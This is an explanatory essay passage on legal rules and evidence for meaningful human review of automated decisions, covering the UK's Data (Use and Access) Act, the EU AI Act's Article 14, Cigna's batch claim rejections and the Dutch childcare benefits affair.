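Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are more permissive than the EU's, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Solely automated decisions were previously banned, with narrow exceptions. Organisations may now make them if they give people information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits apply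 to sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published a draft test in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
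- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. An HR manager who looks at clocking-in data and then decides whether to warn an employee about lateness counts as involved, but designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count. On 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026), so the details could change.

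Spot checks do not meet the draft test, because the unchecked decisions involve no human. A benefits office that reviews 200 of its 10,000 daily decisions makes 9,800 solely automated ones. Sampling may still be the best use of its staff. In Britain, the office would usually have to offer the safeguards to the people affected by those 9,800 decisions, while in the EU it would also need one of the three exceptions.

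Organisations may therefore see having a clerk click through all 10,000 decisions as a cheap way to avoid the duties that come with automation, although it would protect people less than reviewing 200 carefully and admitting that a computer decided the rest. The ICO has long been aware of this danger. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, which the Polish clerks were not.

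Practice still falls short of the guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator as saying that employers would need more safeguards in recruitment than its evidence suggested they had.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

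The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a psychological tendency that laws do not usually name. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

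These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in areas such as hiring and public benefits. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The law that postponed the duties, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement bodies. The same law weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations must now take measures to support learning among staff who work with AI, but no longer have to ensure that those staff know enough about it.

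Article 14 is also difficult to apply. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that it combines a very concrete requirement, a stop button, with very vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system. The article also doesn't mention the system's inputs, although faulty inputs were the problem with Allegheny County's child welfare tool.

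The three laws call for different evidence. The entries on proof in the table are partly inferences, because courts have decided so few cases.

| Rule | Main issue | Useful proof | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether the outcome depends strongly on the automated result | Cases in which staff weighed other facts and departed from the score | A person's final signature |
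| UK test, in draft | Whether a person with authority assessed this decision before it took effect | A record of the person's part in each decision | Spot checks |
| AI Act Article 14 | Whether the reviewer was able to understand, override and stop the system | Design documents, training records, tests of the controls | A warning about automation bias |

None of these rules explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, which courts will have to define. The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch would be good evidence that an organisation meets that level. Without this measurement, an organisation could have well-designed controls and complete records even though its reviewers miss nearly every error.

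### Four conditions an auditor can check

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by four things a reviewer needs to reduce risks. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which someone who is exhausted or cannot stay attentive may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk and giving proper weight to other people's interests.

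A reviewer is effective only if all four conditions hold, although how much of each is enough depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible, so they summarise their view as:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The definitions are abstract, but each one leads to a question that an auditor can investigate with ordinary records.

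| Condition | Question | Records to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | When a reviewer objects, does the outcome change? | Objections that took effect; objections that managers reversed; time left before the decision applied |
| Epistemic access | Did the reviewer see evidence that could have exposed an error? | Files opened before the verdict; results on seeded errors |
| Self-control | Could an attentive person have done this much work in the time? | Cases per shift; breaks; catch rate by hour |
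| Fitting intentions | What does the reviewer gain or lose by objecting? | Targets and bonuses; extra forms; appraisals of staff who object often |

Suppose clerks object to 100 of a computer's decisions and their supervisors restore 90 of them. The clerks can formally override the computer, but this power is mostly what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work.

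An auditor can find incentives that work against a reviewer's intentions, even though a file doesn't show the intentions themselves. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to hire the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the hiring software. If correcting it means interviewing people who look weaker on paper, the two jobs conflict. Accountability can also backfire, because a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may stop overriding, as the emissions experiment suggests.

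The four conditions are a philosophical definition, and nobody has shown that offices passing this kind of audit catch more errors. They also can't replace a measured catch rate, because a reviewer who opens every file and has plenty of time may still fail to recognise an accounting error. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a catch rate is low, because a lack of power and a lack of knowledge need different remedies.

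### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, March 2023) describes how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If a claim did not match, a doctor could reject it in a batch without opening the patient's file. Company records showed that doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

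That adds up to about 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent three minutes on each file, they would have needed 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took 10 seconds to submit 50 claims, so a doctor did not necessarily look at any single claim for even the average of 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process covered routine, low-cost services that patients had already received, and that it used simple sorting to match codes rather than AI. This defence has some merit, since the ICO's draft guidance for British organisations makes a similar distinction. Under that guidance, a system that only applies a rule made by people, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a separate decision. If a mismatch of codes always settled a claim, a doctor's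 signature would add nothing, and the insurer could admit that software had rejected it. But an unusual test can be justified for a particular patient, and a doctor would find the reason in the patient's file.

The four conditions make this case easy to judge. The doctors may have had the power to approve a claim, but they had no access to the relevant facts if they did not open the file. An auditor without medical knowledge could use access logs and timestamps to establish whether they opened it.

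The timestamps can't show how many of the 300,000 rejections were wrong, because many may have been correct under the patients' policies. To find out, someone would have to reopen a random sample. (A figure of 90 percent that often appears beside Cigna's name comes from a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, over a different tool.)

Timestamps are also better evidence that a review was only formal than that it was real. Nobody can assess a medical file in a second, but a doctor who spends five minutes on one may still miss the error, and review times did not predict accuracy in the emissions experiment.

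### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Time logs would probably not have exposed what went wrong in the Netherlands, where officials were heavily involved. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. But they received no information about why the model had scored a person so highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

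An official in that position knows that the computer flagged the file as suspicious, but not why. She can't check the reasons or notice that the flag is based partly on the parent's nationality. She is likely to search the file until she finds an irregularity, and many honest people's files contain one.

A small irregularity could ruin a family because of the rules that applied once it was found. A parliamentary committee examined these rules in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020). Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some owed tens of thousands of euros. An official who could see that a mistake was trivial had little power to reduce the debt. Appealing did not help much either, because the highest administrative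 court accepted this reading until October 2019. The committee criticised parliament, ministers, officials and judges, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Fitting intentions were also missing. The tax authority treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childcare agency. As early as 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

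The affair was only partly a failure of human review. A better explanation of the risk scores might have protected some parents from an investigation, but it would not have changed the repayment rule. The worst harm came from that rule, which some people had chosen and others upheld. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the rules allow a fair outcome before asking whether the reviewer can reach one.

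### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, 8 were guidance documents, and 10 were about two controversial sets of American risk assessment tools. The documents took three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by computers, requiring human discretion, and requiring the human's part to be "meaningful".

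Green reviews experiments and field studies to assess whether people can do what the surveyed policies ask of them. He concludes that the "vast majority" of this research suggests that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies assign them. He also finds that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that when official documents mention research on how people use algorithms, they usually express doubts.

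He then argues that a review requirement that doesn't work is worse than none, because it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Suppose that caseworkers alone get 30 of 1,000 benefit decisions wrong, while an AI alone gets 50 wrong. The agency would not dare to use the AI alone, and adopts it only because a human will review its decisions. If the reviewer fixes 20 errors and spoils 28 correct decisions, as in the earlier example, 58 decisions are now wrong, nearly twice as many as when caseworkers decided alone.

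If the caseworkers had been wrong in 100 cases, the same promise would have helped the public. The argument therefore depends on how the algorithm compares with what it replaces. Green acknowledges research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants, but he also lists government systems with high error rates and biases.

His claim that reviewers fail is weaker if they only have to reduce harm than if they have to be reliable. Article 14 of the AI Act aims to "prevent or minimise" risks. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors isn't reliable, but she may prevent a lot of harm. The experiments on approving an agent's actions show that results vary widely. Sterz and colleagues also warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined when it is effective.

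Green doesn't want to leave decisions to algorithms or to ban them. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages:

1. The agency justifies in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It also provides evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a reviewer.
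2. The agency publishes the justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed it and a democratic process has approved it.

This proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed. In the Dutch case, it might have forced the tax authority to defend its use of nationality in public. It would have done less about the repayment rule, which parliament and the courts already supported. A democratic process can also approve a bad system, particularly if the people it harms are unpopular. The evidence can become outdated too, because a reviewer's catch rate may fall when a new version of the AI makes errors rarer. An agency would have to repeat the first stage after major updates. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not have applied to Cigna.

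### The person nearest the failure

Green also warns that oversight rules let vendors and agencies shift blame onto junior staff. M.C. Elish, who helped coin the term "liability sponge", developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

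The legal outcome of the Uber test car crash in Tempe fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

The first three conditions of Sterz and colleagues help decide when it is fair to blame the reviewer. If she had no power to change the outcome, or no way to know it was wrong, responsibility lies with those who had both. People seem to judge their own responsibility in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that ended in a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. An organisation that gives reviewers only formal authority may therefore have reviewers who don't feel responsible,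 although outsiders will still hold them responsible.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price trace such problems to an assumption behind many laws, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers assume that if a machine lacks judgement or compassion, adding a person who has them will combine the strengths of both. But working with the machine changes how the person behaves. The person also needs time, training and a suitable screen, which lawmakers often leave out of the law. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what the person is for and then regulate the person and machine as one system, as they already do in industries such as nuclear power.

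### What review secures when it catches few errors

The critics mostly judge review by how well it corrects decisions. Defenders of review can reply that people also have a right to be heard, to get an explanation and to know who is answerable. A woman who loses her benefits may want to tell someone that her employer reported the wrong wage. Even if the decision stands, she has had a chance to influence it, and an official has had to defend it to her. Green accepts part of this. He cites the view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, and research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

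A hearing can also find errors that a reviewer would miss, because the claimant knows things that are not in the file. Talking to the claimant after the decision may be more useful for finding these errors than having a reviewer approve it beforehand without comment. The British safeguards are consistent with this, since they give people the right to respond to and contest a decision that nobody reviewed beforehand.

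But a right to contest protects only those who use it. According to the ProPublica investigation, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. None of the people in Michigan's audit of fraud findings had appealed, yet the agency reversed most of the findings that the computer had made alone. Someone has to look for errors in the decisions that people don't appeal, for instance by auditing a random sample.

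The argument from accountability also doesn't justify rubber-stamping. A clerk who hasn't read the file can't explain the decision, and a clerk who can't change the decision can't help the claimant by hearing them out. If the first three conditions describe responsibility correctly, neither clerk is properly answerable for the decision. The argument can justify keeping a reviewer who listens and gives reasons but catches only 20 percent of errors. An organisation that relies on it should check whether claimants reach a person, how long that takes, and how often the conversation changes the result.

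The person who answers for a system does not have to be the one who handles the case. A clerk can hear the claimant while a named senior official answers for the choice of AI, the staffing and the error rate. Responsibility would then fall on someone with power over the causes of errors, which would make a moral crumple zone less likely.

### Should the law regulate automation bias itself?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question how Article 14 treats automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias. The limited effect of the warnings to Skitka's students suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. A provider could comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, which might not change how reviewers behave.

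The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which has less control over some of the causes. The provider can change the screen and decide whether the AI's answer appears first, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles and whether her manager punishes overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both should be accountable, and that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

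They also consider whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring only awareness. The main difficulty is proving bias. If a reviewer approves one wrong decision, a court can't easily tell whether she deferred to the AI or would have made the same mistake alone. The pathology experiment had the same problem, even though it recorded the experts' earlier estimates. An office can measure bias across many decisions by withholding the AI's advice in a random share of cases, but this can't prove that an individual reviewer was biased.

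Sterz and colleagues raise a different objection, that Article 14 names automation bias but not the many other things that can spoil a review, such as exhaustion, low motivation and other biases. Naming automation bias does prevent a provider from claiming that nobody foresaw it. But a company that concentrates on that bias may neglect the other problems, including the tendency to reject good advice.

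A law could avoid these problems by regulating the result, for example by requiring deployers to report their reviewers' catch rate for serious errors and their false override rate. A low catch rate would then require a remedy whether bias, tiredness or ignorance had caused it, and the court would not have to decide what the reviewer was thinking. Lawmakers should be careful about setting a fixed minimum, though, because a deployer could meet it by planting easy errors in the test cases. A regulator or an independent auditor would have to choose those cases.
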